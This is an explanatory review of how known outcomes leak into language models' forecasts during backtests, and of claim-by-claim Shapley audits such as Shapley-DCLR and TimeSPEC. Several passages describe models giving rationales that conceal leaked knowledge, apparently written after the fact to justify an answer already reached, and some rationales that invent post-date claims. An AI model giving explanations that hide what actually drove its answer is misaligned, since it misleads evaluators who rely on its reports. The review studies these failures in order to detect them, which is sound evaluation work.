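# Leaked knowledge or reasoning: what language models' explanations reveal about the accuracy of their past forecasts

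## How a known outcome gets into a forecast and its explanation

Large language models can forecast events. A researcher asks the model about an event, such as an election or a court ruling, and the model returns a probability and a rationale, which is a written explanation of that probability. The most trustworthy test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and score the answers once they have. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) calls this the gold standard, but notes that it can take months or years. That is too slow for anyone who wants to compare new models as they come out.

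So researchers mostly run backtests instead: they test the forecaster on past questions whose outcomes they already know. The scores come at once. The price is an assumption, that the model forecasts only from what the public knew at the time. If the outcome has reached the model by some route, a right answer may owe little to reasoning, and the rationale may read just as well either way. (People have a related weakness, hindsight bias: once they know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was.)

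### Two dates and a score

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is asked whether a town's closed bridge will reopen before 1 July 2025. The backtest sets an as-of date of 1 March 2025, so the model should forecast from that date, using only information that was public by then. Reasoning that follows this rule is called ex-ante reasoning. In this example, the bridge reopens on 12 June.

The other date is the model's training cutoff, after which its training data contain nothing. If the cutoff is December 2025, the training data may include reports of the reopening. If the cutoff is April 2025, they cannot include those reports, but they may still include a month of local news published after the as-of date.

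The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast that the bridge would open scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the bridge had stayed shut, the same forecast would have scored 0.36. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast made with no knowledge.

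Now suppose the model could justify at most 60% from the March evidence, but it has also learned from the June reports and answers 95%. Its score improves by 0.1575, from 0.16 to 0.0025. This improvement comes from leakage, which is the use of information in a forecast that became public only after the as-of date. The part of a backtest score due to leakage is called inflation. On a real question, we see only the 95%, which might also have been a good forecast without leakage.

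### The routes by which an outcome arrives

The most obvious route is through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model retains from its training text. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) observes that when an event is in the training data, recalling the outcome may be the easiest way to answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that the events that settle an outcome also lead to articles written between the as-of date and the training cutoff. A model trained on those articles picks up information about the outcome, even if the question itself never appeared in the text. A model told that it is September 2008 may also draw on a general sense of how that autumn went without recalling any particular result, and *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) counts this as hindsight too.

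Late training data can leak outcomes, and it can also give a model better background on recent questions. This second advantage, called recency, is fair, but it complicates any comparison of scores before and after the cutoff.

The obvious precaution is to use only questions that resolved after a model's training cutoff, but these are becoming scarce. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) lists the published cutoffs of some current models. GPT-5.5's training data end in December 2025, those of Gemini 3.6 Flash three months later, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 in June 2026. Almost any past event a researcher might ask about falls within Claude Opus 5.5's training period.

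Published cutoff dates can also be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the place. They do not count this as proof, because in October the press was already discussing a possible visit and the model could have guessed. A developer's standing instructions to a model can also include later news. The instructions for Claude's chat service reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Jia also found errors in the other direction. On a forecasting task, measured knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the developer's stated date. Paleka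 and colleagues recommend adding a buffer of a few months to the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as a strict upper bound.

A known outcome can also enter a forecast through retrieved documents. Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and in a backtest the researcher restricts the search to pages dated before the as-of date. But pages change after publication, and search engines often have the wrong date for them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September 2024. The search returned a page dated January that highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October.

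*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports major leaks in the date-filtered Google results for 71% of its questions. One question, with an as-of date in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that was itself harmless, but the page's box of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal that an event didn't happen by leaving it out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war.

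Even if a filter removes every sentence written after the forecast date, the search ranking can still hint at what happened later, because search engines use present-day software to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. When the search was for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

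The question itself can reveal the outcome. This route is the easiest to overlook because the model doesn't have to remember or retrieve anything. Paleka and colleagues compare it to a time traveller from 2035 asking whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since otherwise the traveller could not yet know how to grade the reply. The same thing happens in backtests. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a sensible question in 2021, but in a backtest run in 2025 the answer can only be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question has already resolved. At least 3.8% of the questions in a set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified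 by the time of the test.

A question's wording can also reveal the outcome, especially when researchers write the question from news reports after the event. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this in advance, so a forecaster that recognises the style can answer yes without reasoning about Detroit. To test how well such shortcuts work, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from the same source and gave it no documents. It reached up to 80% accuracy on later questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%.

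Data supplied with a question can also reveal the outcome. Fezzi asked models whether cancer trials would run to completion and found that, for a trial that stopped early, the public registry records the number of patients enrolled by the time it stopped. That number reflects the outcome, though it looks like part of the trial's design. Ranking trials by this number divided by planned enrolment, without using a model, placed a completed trial above a stopped one about 76% of the time. Ranking them by planned enrolment alone did no better than chance.

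### Answer leakage and evidence leakage

These examples include two kinds of leakage. Answer leakage reveals the outcome itself, as in a report that the bridge has reopened. Evidence leakage reveals later information that makes the outcome easier to guess without stating it, as in a May report that the repairs had finished ahead of schedule.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) give an example of evidence leakage in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They asked a model to rank five health-care stocks by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, and it got the order right. Its rationale cited the global outbreak of COVID-19 and the vaccine announcement that Moderna, one of the five companies, made on 31 January 2020. No analyst knew either fact on the as-of date, although neither is itself a ranking of the stocks.

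It would be natural to suppose that partial leaks do only modest damage. Zhang and Stadie show why the Brier score rewards them so well. They assume that leaked information moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. The remaining error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of what it was, and because the score squares the error, the saving is

honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*)

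On the bridge question, a leak with *w* = 0.5 moves the forecast from 60% to 80%. The score drops from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the gain from knowing the outcome outright. A leak with *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full gain, yet it moves the forecast only to 72%, which would hardly raise suspicion. The formula leaves out misleading leaked information, which surely exists.

It also implies that leaks improve scores most when the outcome was a surprise. For the bridge, full knowledge of the outcome would improve the score by 0.64 if the honest forecast had been 20%, but by almost nothing if it had been 95%.

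### Four combinations of forecast and rationale

Whether a forecast depended on leakage is one matter, and whether the rationale shows any is another. That gives four cases.

| | The rationale shows leaked information | The rationale looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecast depended on leakage** | Open leak | Hidden leak |
| **The forecast did not depend on leakage** | Idle leak | Honest forecast |

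A leak is easy to catch when the rationale openly states the leaked fact. Zhang and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. The rationale cited a settlement with the US securities regulator and a $20 million fine. The settlement was reached on 29 September, but the model dated it to late August. When the researchers re-ran the model on different subsets of the rationale's claims, the claim about the fine affected the forecast most.

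A forecast made without knowledge of the outcome can score much worse than one made with it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. The model could not have learned the outcome in training because its cutoff was earlier. It noted that countries had been signing at about one a month, used a standard formula for randomly timed events to calculate a 63% chance of at least one signature, and answered 67%. No country signed. The reasoning was sound, but the forecast's Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

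A leak is idle if it doesn't change the forecast. Suppose the rationale about the bridge mentions that the mayor resigned in August 2025, but the forecast would have been 60% without that sentence too. This still breaks the rule, but Zhang and colleagues regard it as a less serious failure than a leaked claim that moves the prediction. They also found false alarms, where models had made up claims dated after the as-of date. These appeared in a few rationales for questions that resolved after every tested model's cutoff, with no search allowed.

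Leaked knowledge is hard to detect when the explanation doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. It gave a probability of 4%, and there was no ceasefire. Its rationale described lasting ceasefires within a year as relatively rare and gave 10–20% as a rough anchor. The published extract contains no facts from 2023 or later. Li and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was post hoc, written to justify an answer the model had already reached.

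Readers who suspect that the model knew the outcome may be right, but the rationale isn't enough to tell. A careful person with no knowledge of 2023 could have written the same words and also arrived at 4%. Over hundreds of questions, though, models did much better on outcomes their training covered than on later ones, even when their rationales showed no sign of leaked knowledge, which supports the suspicion. A reader who judges by the rationale alone will flag the visible leak, which didn't affect the forecast, and miss the hidden one.

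### Knowing, using and disclosing

People arguing about leakage often treat three separate questions as one: whether the model had information about the outcome, whether that information affected the forecast, and whether the rationale shows it.

A model can know an outcome, because its weights store it or a search returned it, without using it. It uses the outcome only if its forecast would have been different without that information. Zhang and Stadie make this distinction in their account of *w*, which depends both on whether the model absorbed the fact and on whether it can apply it. Jia likewise measures what a model recalls about a date separately from whether seeing the date changes its decisions. *TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to respect an as-of date, calls leakage a problem of knowledge use, not of knowledge storage. On that view, a model that knows what happened in 2024 could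 still forecast that year fairly by not using what it knows. Whether any model can be trusted to do so is a separate, empirical question.

Disclosure concerns what the rationale says. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer, but a faithful rationale doesn't guarantee a fair forecast. The rationale about Musk's fine seems to have been fairly faithful, yet the forecast was worthless as evidence of skill. In a hidden leak, the model had learned the outcome and used it, but the rationale discloses neither fact.

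A model can also know an outcome without using it in its forecast. Fezzi showed models the design of each cancer trial without its name and asked for its registry number, which nobody could guess from the design. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the exact number for nearly half the trials, so it must have recognised them. Its forecasts for those trials were no more accurate than its forecasts for the rest.

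## Splitting a rationale into claims and weighing each one

A rationale often mixes facts that were public on the as-of date with facts that came out later, and some of the later facts may have had no effect on the forecast. A single verdict on the whole text would hide these differences. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the rationale into atomic claims, or single checkable assertions. For each claim, they find out when the public could first have known it and how far it moved the forecast. They then calculate how much of the rationale's total influence comes from leaked claims.

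### Origins in fact checking

The method of splitting text into claims comes from research on fact-checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies. Marking whole sentences as right or wrong was too crude, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore broke each biography into atomic facts and scored it by the fraction that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%.

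This score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact is equally important. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies, but in a forecast, one fact may decide the answer while ten others are background. Zhang and colleagues also split the text into claims, but they check dates instead of comparing the claims with Wikipedia, and they weight each claim by its influence on the forecast.

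### Extracting the claims and dating them

An admissible claim contains one assertion, makes sense on its own and states a fact, not an opinion or a prediction. In the bridge example, where the as-of date is 1 March 2025, a rationale might include the sentence "The council approved extra money in February, and the builders finished in May." Only the second half is leaked, so the audit has to treat the halves separately.

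The paper gives two accounts of who splits a rationale into claims. In one appendix, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 extracts the claims from a finished rationale. In another, the forecasting model lists them while forecasting. It is instructed to list the facts it will use, give the date each first became public, reason from those facts alone and then state a forecast. The audit then uses this list unchanged, so it covers only what the forecaster listed.

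Each claim *c* then needs a date. Zhang and colleagues write *τ*(*c*) for the earliest time at which the claim was public knowledge or followed from public knowledge. The claim counts as leaked if that time is later than the as-of date:

*ℓ*(*c*) = 1 if *τ*(*c*) > as-of date, and 0 otherwise

The date when a claim could first be known can differ from the date that appears in it. The basketball player Kevin Durant averaged 26.0 points a game in the 2018–19 season, but nobody could know that figure until April 2019, when the season's statistics were final.

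The forecaster can date a late event too early, so a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, judges whether each date is plausible. If a date is missing or implausible, the system runs a web search and has a model look for the earliest reliable date in up to three results.

A vague date counts as the last day of its period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but also causes some false alarms. With an as-of date of 1 December 2019, for example, a claim dated only "2019" would count as leaked even if it had been public since January. The check may also wrongly mark a sound inference as leaked. The definition of *τ* treats a claim as fair if a good analyst could have worked it out, even if nobody had yet published it, but a search finds only the date of publication.

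### Nine classes of claim

Zhang and colleagues sort claims into nine classes, C0 to C8, and check dates only for the five classes in the middle. Searching for every date would be slow, and it is unnecessary for claims such as statements of the outcome, which are always leaked, or definitions, which never are. The examples below apply the classes to the bridge question.

| Class | Kind of claim | Example | Treatment |
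|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Timeless definition | A toll is a charge for using a road or bridge | Never leaked |
| C1 | Stable attribute | The bridge has two lanes | Safe, if still true on the as-of date |
| C2 | State at a given time | The bridge was still closed in February | Check: earliest source that confirms it |
| C3 | Measurement | Repairs had cost £2 million by January | Check: date of release |
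| C4 | Comparison | These repairs have cost more than the last ones | Check: latest date among the things compared |
| C5 | Event | The council approved extra money on 10 February | Check: date of the event or its announcement |
| C6 | Publication | A newspaper report of 20 February predicted a June reopening | Check: date of publication |
| C7 | The outcome itself | The bridge reopened on 12 June | Always leaked |
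| C8 | Consequence of the outcome | Traffic in the town centre fell after the reopening | Always leaked |

When a claim fits several classes, the classifier assigns it to the first that applies in the order C7, C8, C6, C3, C4, C5, C2, C1, C0, which starts with the certain leaks. C2 also includes any time-dependent claim that fits no other class, so every claim ends up in exactly one class. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 30–50% of claims fell into the four classes that need no date check.

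The saving depends on sorting the claims correctly. C1 is the riskiest of the automatic classes because an attribute that seems permanent can change. If the council widened the bridge during the repairs, the claim "the bridge has four lanes" would look like background information but be leaked knowledge.

### Measuring each claim's influence

To measure influence, Zhang and colleagues ask the same model the question again but show it only some of the claims. They write *v*(*S*) for the model's answer when given the set of claims *S*. For a yes-or-no question, *v*(*S*) is the probability of yes. For a question about a salary, it is the predicted amount. The model keeps everything it learned in training, so its answer with no claims, *v*(∅), still reflects that knowledge.

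Removing one claim at a time and measuring how far the forecast moves would be simpler, but this method fails when claims overlap. If two claims both report the reopening, removing either one changes nothing because the other still reveals the answer, so both appear to have no influence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, the clone does the removed agent's work, so the agent gets too little credit.

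The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with overlap by considering every order in which the claims could be added. In each order, claim *i* moves the forecast by some amount when it arrives. Its Shapley value *φ*ᵢ is the average of these amounts. For *n* claims, the formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out claim *i*, and *s* is the number of claims in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the claims in *S* come before claim *i*. The second bracket is the change from adding claim *i* when the model has already been given the claims in *S*.

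For example, suppose there are two claims about the bridge. Claim A, from a report in May, is that the repairs finished ahead of schedule. Claim B, from January, is that the council had set aside the full cost of the repairs. The model gives a 40% chance of reopening in time with no claims, 70% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 90% with both. Subtracting the 40% starting point gives scores of 0 for no claims, 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for both.

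If A comes first, it adds 0.3 and B then adds 0.2. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.4. The Shapley values are the averages:

A: (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35

B: (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15

The claims' Shapley values add up to 0.5, the full distance the forecast moved. This always holds, and the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies both this condition and three others. Two of those are that a claim that never changes the forecast gets zero credit and that interchangeable claims get equal credit.

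### Avoiding all the subsets

The number of subsets doubles with each added claim, so eight claims have 256 subsets, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Rationales typically contain 10–20 claims. Zhang and colleagues run every subset when there are at most eight claims, and a sample of at most 1,200 subsets when there are more.

They draw the sample with Leverage SHAP, a method Musco and Witter (2024) developed in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* for explaining machine-learning models in general. It relies on the known result that Shapley values solve a regression problem. The regression gives each claim a number so that the numbers in every subset add up, as closely as possible, to the change in forecast that the subset produced. The full regression uses all the subsets, but a well-chosen sample gives nearly the same solution.

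To choose a subset, the method first picks a size at random, with every size from 1 to *n* − 1 equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. It picks the size first because middle-sized subsets are by far the most numerous, so a plain random draw from all the subsets would rarely show what a claim does when it is almost alone or when nearly all the others are present. The version that Zhang and colleagues use also runs the complement, which contains all the claims the subset left out.

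The number of runs needed grows roughly as *n* log *n*, not as 2ⁿ. Musco and Witter prove that, with high probability, the estimated values fit the regression almost as well as the true ones. This limits the average error across claims but doesn't guarantee that any particular claim's value is accurate, so a long rationale in which one claim has most of the influence deserves some caution.

### The share carried by leaked claims

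The last step combines the dates with the influences. Zhang and colleagues call the result the Shapley-weighted Decision-Critical Leakage Rate, or Shapley-DCLR:

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |*φ*ᵢ| *ℓ*ᵢ / Σ |*φ*ᵢ|

The numerator is the total influence of the leaked claims, and the denominator is the total influence of all the claims. The formula uses absolute values, so a claim that lowers the forecast counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. In the bridge example, claim A is leaked and claim B is not, so Shapley-DCLR is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. If no claim moves the forecast, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

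A plain count would give 0.50 here, because one of the two claims is leaked. Papers on training models to respect an as-of date, such as *TEMPO* and *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), use unweighted rates like this. Weighting the claims is clearly better for distinguishing a leak that drove the forecast from a stray remark.

Shapley-DCLR still doesn't measure how much leaks inflate accuracy, because its formula doesn't include the outcome. A value of 0.70 is compatible with a leak that greatly improved the Brier score, barely changed it or even made it worse. Zhang and Stadie call an average leakage rate "the wrong audit object" because leaks raise scores mainly on questions where the outcome was a surprise and the training data covered it well. Their objection still applies when claims are weighted by their influence within each rationale.

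### The case of Musk's tweet

Zhang and colleagues work through the whole method on the forecast about Elon Musk's Tesla tweet. The forecast had an as-of date of 1 September 2018, and its rationale contained seven claims, few enough to run all 128 subsets.

Three claims were about events in August: the tweet on the 7th, the jump in Tesla's share price, and the announcement on the 22nd of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three more were about Musk's settlement with the SEC, and the date check changed their dates from late August to 29 September. The remaining claim was that the $20 million fine exceeded the question's $1 million threshold. That claim is a measurement (C3), but it also reveals the outcome, so it goes into C7.

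Shapley-DCLR was 0.462, and the claim about the fine had the highest Shapley value, 0.232. The published values seem to have been rescaled to add up to 1. In the paper's case on Kevin Durant's 2019 contract, the only leaked claim has a value of 0.222 and Shapley-DCLR is 22.2%. If the values here were rescaled in the same way, the fine accounts for half of the leaked influence, and the three settlement claims share the other half.

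On this reading, leaked claims make up 57% of the rationale but account for 46% of its influence. The most influential claim was leaked, but leaked claims had less influence on average than safe ones. Overlap between claims may explain this, since the claim that there was a settlement adds little information once the model has been given the claim about the fine.

The class labels in this example don't match the paper's table. Zhang and colleagues label the August events C0 and the settlement claims C4, but the table uses C0 for timeless definitions, C4 for comparisons and C5 for dated events. Correcting the labels wouldn't change the metric as long as the August dates are right, but it would reduce the work saved. Zhang and colleagues report that only three of the seven claims needed a date check, but under the table's definitions six would have needed one.

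The mix-up also shows how a sorting error could hide a leak, because claims in C0 skip the date check. The settlement claims had August dates, like the real August events, and only the date check exposed them. If the classifier had put them in C0 as well, the audit would have counted all three as safe.

### Claims that matter only together

Checking claims one by one can miss what they mean in combination. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) shuffled the events in summaries of books and television episodes and had a model write each new sequence as a smooth story. Every event was still true, but the story was false because the new order reversed causes and effects. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.45 at distinguishing the true summaries from the false ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini did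 better when it judged each text as a whole, but still scored only 64.23.

The equivalent in a forecast is a leaked connection between two fair facts. Suppose a rationale says that floods in January led the builders to hire a second crew. Both facts might have been public by 1 March, while the connection came out only in an interview in May. An extractor that keeps the two facts but drops the word "led" loses the leak. To avoid this, the extractor has to detect the connection and make it a separate claim with its own date. In *ElementCheck* (2026), a model rates sentences for this kind of complexity before splitting them, partly by whether checking a sentence requires combining two or more facts.

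*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that any score built on claims also depends on how finely the text is divided. In the bridge example, suppose the extractor divides claim A into two halves that have no effect unless the model sees both. The plain share of leaked claims rises from 50% to 67%, although the rationale is the same. Shapley-DCLR is less sensitive to the division, rising only from 0.70 to 0.73. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that finer splitting improved fact checking when each piece had its own evidence and a reliable label. With coarse evidence or noisy labels, it could make no difference or make fact checking worse.

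Shapley values do take combinations into account, because they are calculated by testing claims together. But they divide a joint effect equally among the claims that produced it, which can give an odd measure of leakage. Suppose claim A, which is leaked, is that the builders received their bonus, and claim B is that their contract pays a bonus only if the bridge reopens before 1 July. Either claim alone may not change the forecast, but together they reveal that the bridge reopened before 1 July. Each gets half the credit, so Shapley-DCLR is 0.50, even though the forecast wouldn't have changed without the leaked claim.

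If instead A or B alone is enough to move the forecast the whole way, Shapley-DCLR is again 0.50, even though the forecast would have been the same without the leak. The table compares these cases with the original example, and claim A is the leaked one in all of them.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley-DCLR | Movement lost without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 80% |
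| **A and B work only together** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| **Either one is enough** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |

Shapley-DCLR therefore shares out credit among the claims, and doesn't measure how much of the forecast would disappear without the leak. Comparing the forecast from all the claims with the forecast from the safe claims alone measures that, and the same runs provide both forecasts. Both measures seem worth reporting.

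Equal sharing causes no trouble when all the overlapping claims are leaked. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an appeal over disability benefits, all five claims described the court's later decision. Each had a Shapley value of 0.200, and Shapley-DCLR was 100%. Removing one claim at a time might have found hardly any influence, since four others would always have remained. (One of the five gave only the date of the decision, and it is odd that this should count exactly as much as the ruling.)

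### Judgements and weightings

Much of a forecast is judgement rather than fact. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about the bridge and still disagree about how much a history of delays should count against a builder's promise. Min and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit nuanced or debatable content. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with extraction rules that exclude predictions, speculation and subjective judgements.

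The rule against listing predictions as claims is hard to apply in practice. One claim in a rationale on the health-care stocks was that established companies would probably return less than Moderna, which was growing because of its COVID-19 vaccine work. This is a prediction that contains a leaked fact, so under the rules it shouldn't have been on the list. But it had the highest Shapley value in that rationale, at 0.193, so excluding it would have removed the rationale's most influential leak from the audit.

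A model's weighting of evidence can reflect knowledge of the outcome without containing any fact that can be dated. In Li and colleagues' ceasefire example, the step down from the 10–20% anchor to the 4% forecast contains no atomic claim to check. The selection of facts can also reflect such knowledge. A model that knows the bridge reopened could list four encouraging facts from February and leave out four discouraging ones, and every claim it listed would pass a date check.

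The measure of influence leaves out judgements too. When the researchers run the model on a subset of claims, they give it the listed facts but not the reasoning that weighed them. The Shapley values then divide up the new forecast, which may differ from the original. If the original forecast for the bridge was 95% and the model gives only 70% when it is given all the listed facts, the remaining 25 points came from something else. An auditor could look for such gaps with little extra work. Finding none would be only weakly reassuring, because a model that has memorised the outcome may give 95% both times.

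## What claim-by-claim audits have found and what they cannot see

Zhang and colleagues ran their audit on 2,769 yes-or-no questions and three models: Qwen3.5-35B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.5. They took 1,942 of the questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting-tournament questions. These had resolved before every model's training cutoff, so the models could have learned the outcomes in training. The other 827 came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, and resolved after every cutoff. They serve as controls because a model working without search has no access to their outcomes, so any leak the audit reports there is a false alarm.

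In the simplest test, the models had no search and were told to use nothing from after the as-of date. Shapley-DCLR, the share of a rationale's influence that leaked claims carry, was 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% for the three models on the older questions, whose outcomes they could have learned. On the controls it was 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The rates on the older questions were five to nine times as high, so the audit detects a real effect.

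The low leakage rates don't rule out leakage, because the audit may miss some leaks. The controls contain no leaks from training, so they measure false alarms but not misses. Measuring misses would require auditing rationales from a model that had certainly learned the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie made such a model by planting outcomes in its training text, but they used it to test comparisons of scores, not this audit. Zhang and colleagues also report no accuracy for the control questions, so nobody can check whether a model with a 1% leakage rate still did suspiciously well on the older questions.

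### TimeSPEC: auditing while forecasting

The same method can clean up a forecast before anyone scores it. Zhang and colleagues built a system called TimeSPEC that works in four steps:

1. Generate. The system searches the web for pages from before the as-of date and gives the results to the model. The model lists dated facts, reasons from them and drafts a forecast.
2. Check. A second model sorts the listed facts into the nine classes and judges their dates. It looks up uncertain dates in a further search.
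3. Regenerate. If any fact is leaked, the forecaster writes a new answer without it, and the system checks that answer too. It gets only one retry.
4. Aggregate. After any leak, the forecaster makes its final forecast from the facts that passed, taken from both drafts. The system then deletes any late fact that has crept back into the list.

In the third step, according to the published prompt, the forecaster receives its previous list of facts again, with a note of which ones to avoid. In the bridge example, the prompt would include "the bridge reopened on 12 June" while asking for a rationale that doesn't rely on it. In *TEMPO*, which re-runs TimeSPEC with some changes, the prompt lists the leaked facts under an instruction not to use them. The last step leaves those facts out, but it draws partly on evidence that the model gathered while the answer was in its prompt.

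### Stocks, salaries and court cases

Zhang and colleagues compared TimeSPEC with three simpler set-ups on tasks where they expected leakage to matter to different degrees. All the forecasts came from Qwen3.5-35B.

In each of the stock task's 100 questions, the model ranks five companies by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. The salary task covers 137 basketball contracts, and the score is 1 minus the relative error. In the court task, the model predicts whether the party that brought the case will win, for 100 cases. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so a 50% forecast always gets 0.75.

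| Set-up | Stocks: leakage | Stocks: score | Salaries: leakage | Salaries: score | Courts: leakage | Courts: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date instruction only** | 26.0% | 0.704 | 58.5% | 0.635 | 11.7% | 0.815 |
| **With checking, no search** | 10.2% | 0.602 | 11.3% | 0.555 | 5.6% | 0.813 |
| **With search, no checking** | 73.3% | 0.724 | 61.7% | 0.889 | 32.5% | 0.835 |
| **TimeSPEC (both)** | 12.2% | 0.613 | 12.8% | 0.695 | 5.9% | 0.818 |

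Leakage here is measured by Shapley-DCLR. Search without checking gave the highest scores and the most leakage on every task, because date filters let later pages through. The most influential claim was often a leaked one. This was true of 70.8% of the salary rationales with a date instruction alone, and 80.0% of the stock rationales with search.

Checking without search reduced leakage slightly more than TimeSPEC did on all three tasks. Search improved accuracy, mainly on salaries. These results fit poorly with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, from their larger experiment, that both search and checking are necessary.

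The low figures are also partly circular, because the checker inside these systems and the audit that grades them use the same prompt to classify and date claims. If the checker accepts a wrong date during forecasting, the audit may well accept it too.

The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. *TEMPO* ran the same three tasks with the same model as Zhang and colleagues, but counted the unweighted share of leaked claims. With date-filtered search, it found 6.8% for stocks and 3.7% for salaries, compared with 73.3% and 61.7% in the earlier study. The earlier study's weighting by influence can't explain a gap this size, because 72.8% of the five most influential claims in its stock rationales were leaked. The two studies used different prompts, search settings and date checkers, and the checker in *TEMPO* judged whether dates were plausible without looking anything up. Leakage rates from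 different audits are therefore hardly comparable.

### Three forecasts, before and after cleaning

Kevin Durant agreed on 30 June 2019 to join the Brooklyn Nets, a basketball team, for about $41.06 million a year. The as-of date was 23 June. Given only a date instruction, the model forecast $41.0 million, and one of its five claims reported the contract, with the source dated to "late June 2019". The checker without search passed this claim because it couldn't distinguish a rumour before 23 June from the announcement a week later. The audit's own rule for vague dates would have dated the source to 30 June and flagged the claim.

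TimeSPEC did look up the date and removed the claim. Its forecast fell to $29.5 million, 28.2% too low. Zhang and colleagues call this error honest and describe $29.5 million as roughly the most that league rules allow for a veteran like Durant. But the original rationale put that maximum at about $39.9 million, and the audit accepted that claim as fair. If that figure is right, a forecaster who relied on it would have come within 3% of the real contract without any leak. About nine-tenths of the gap between the two forecasts would then come from valid evidence that TimeSPEC lost or misread.

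The ranking of health-care stocks that included Moderna shows the opposite problem. With a date instruction alone, five of the nine claims were leaked and Shapley-DCLR was 55.7%. Checking without search removed the claims about the pandemic and the vaccine announcement, which lowered Shapley-DCLR to 30.5%, but it missed a share price from January 2020 and a vague mention of a "vaccine development catalyst" from March.

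TimeSPEC brought the figure to 0.0%, with every fact dated 2019 or earlier. It still ranked Moderna first, for the weak reason that the shares had recovered during 2019 after the company's stock-market debut. Its main mistake was putting Dexcom fourth when it came second, and it scored 0.85. Zhang and colleagues present this as what an honest analyst could have inferred. Yet they also write that a model that ranks these stocks well is probably drawing on later knowledge, and 0.85 is a good score. A random ranking would put Moderna first one time in five, so a single case can't show whether the model used later knowledge. The audit can't show this either, because it would give 0.0% whether or not the model remembered the pandemic.

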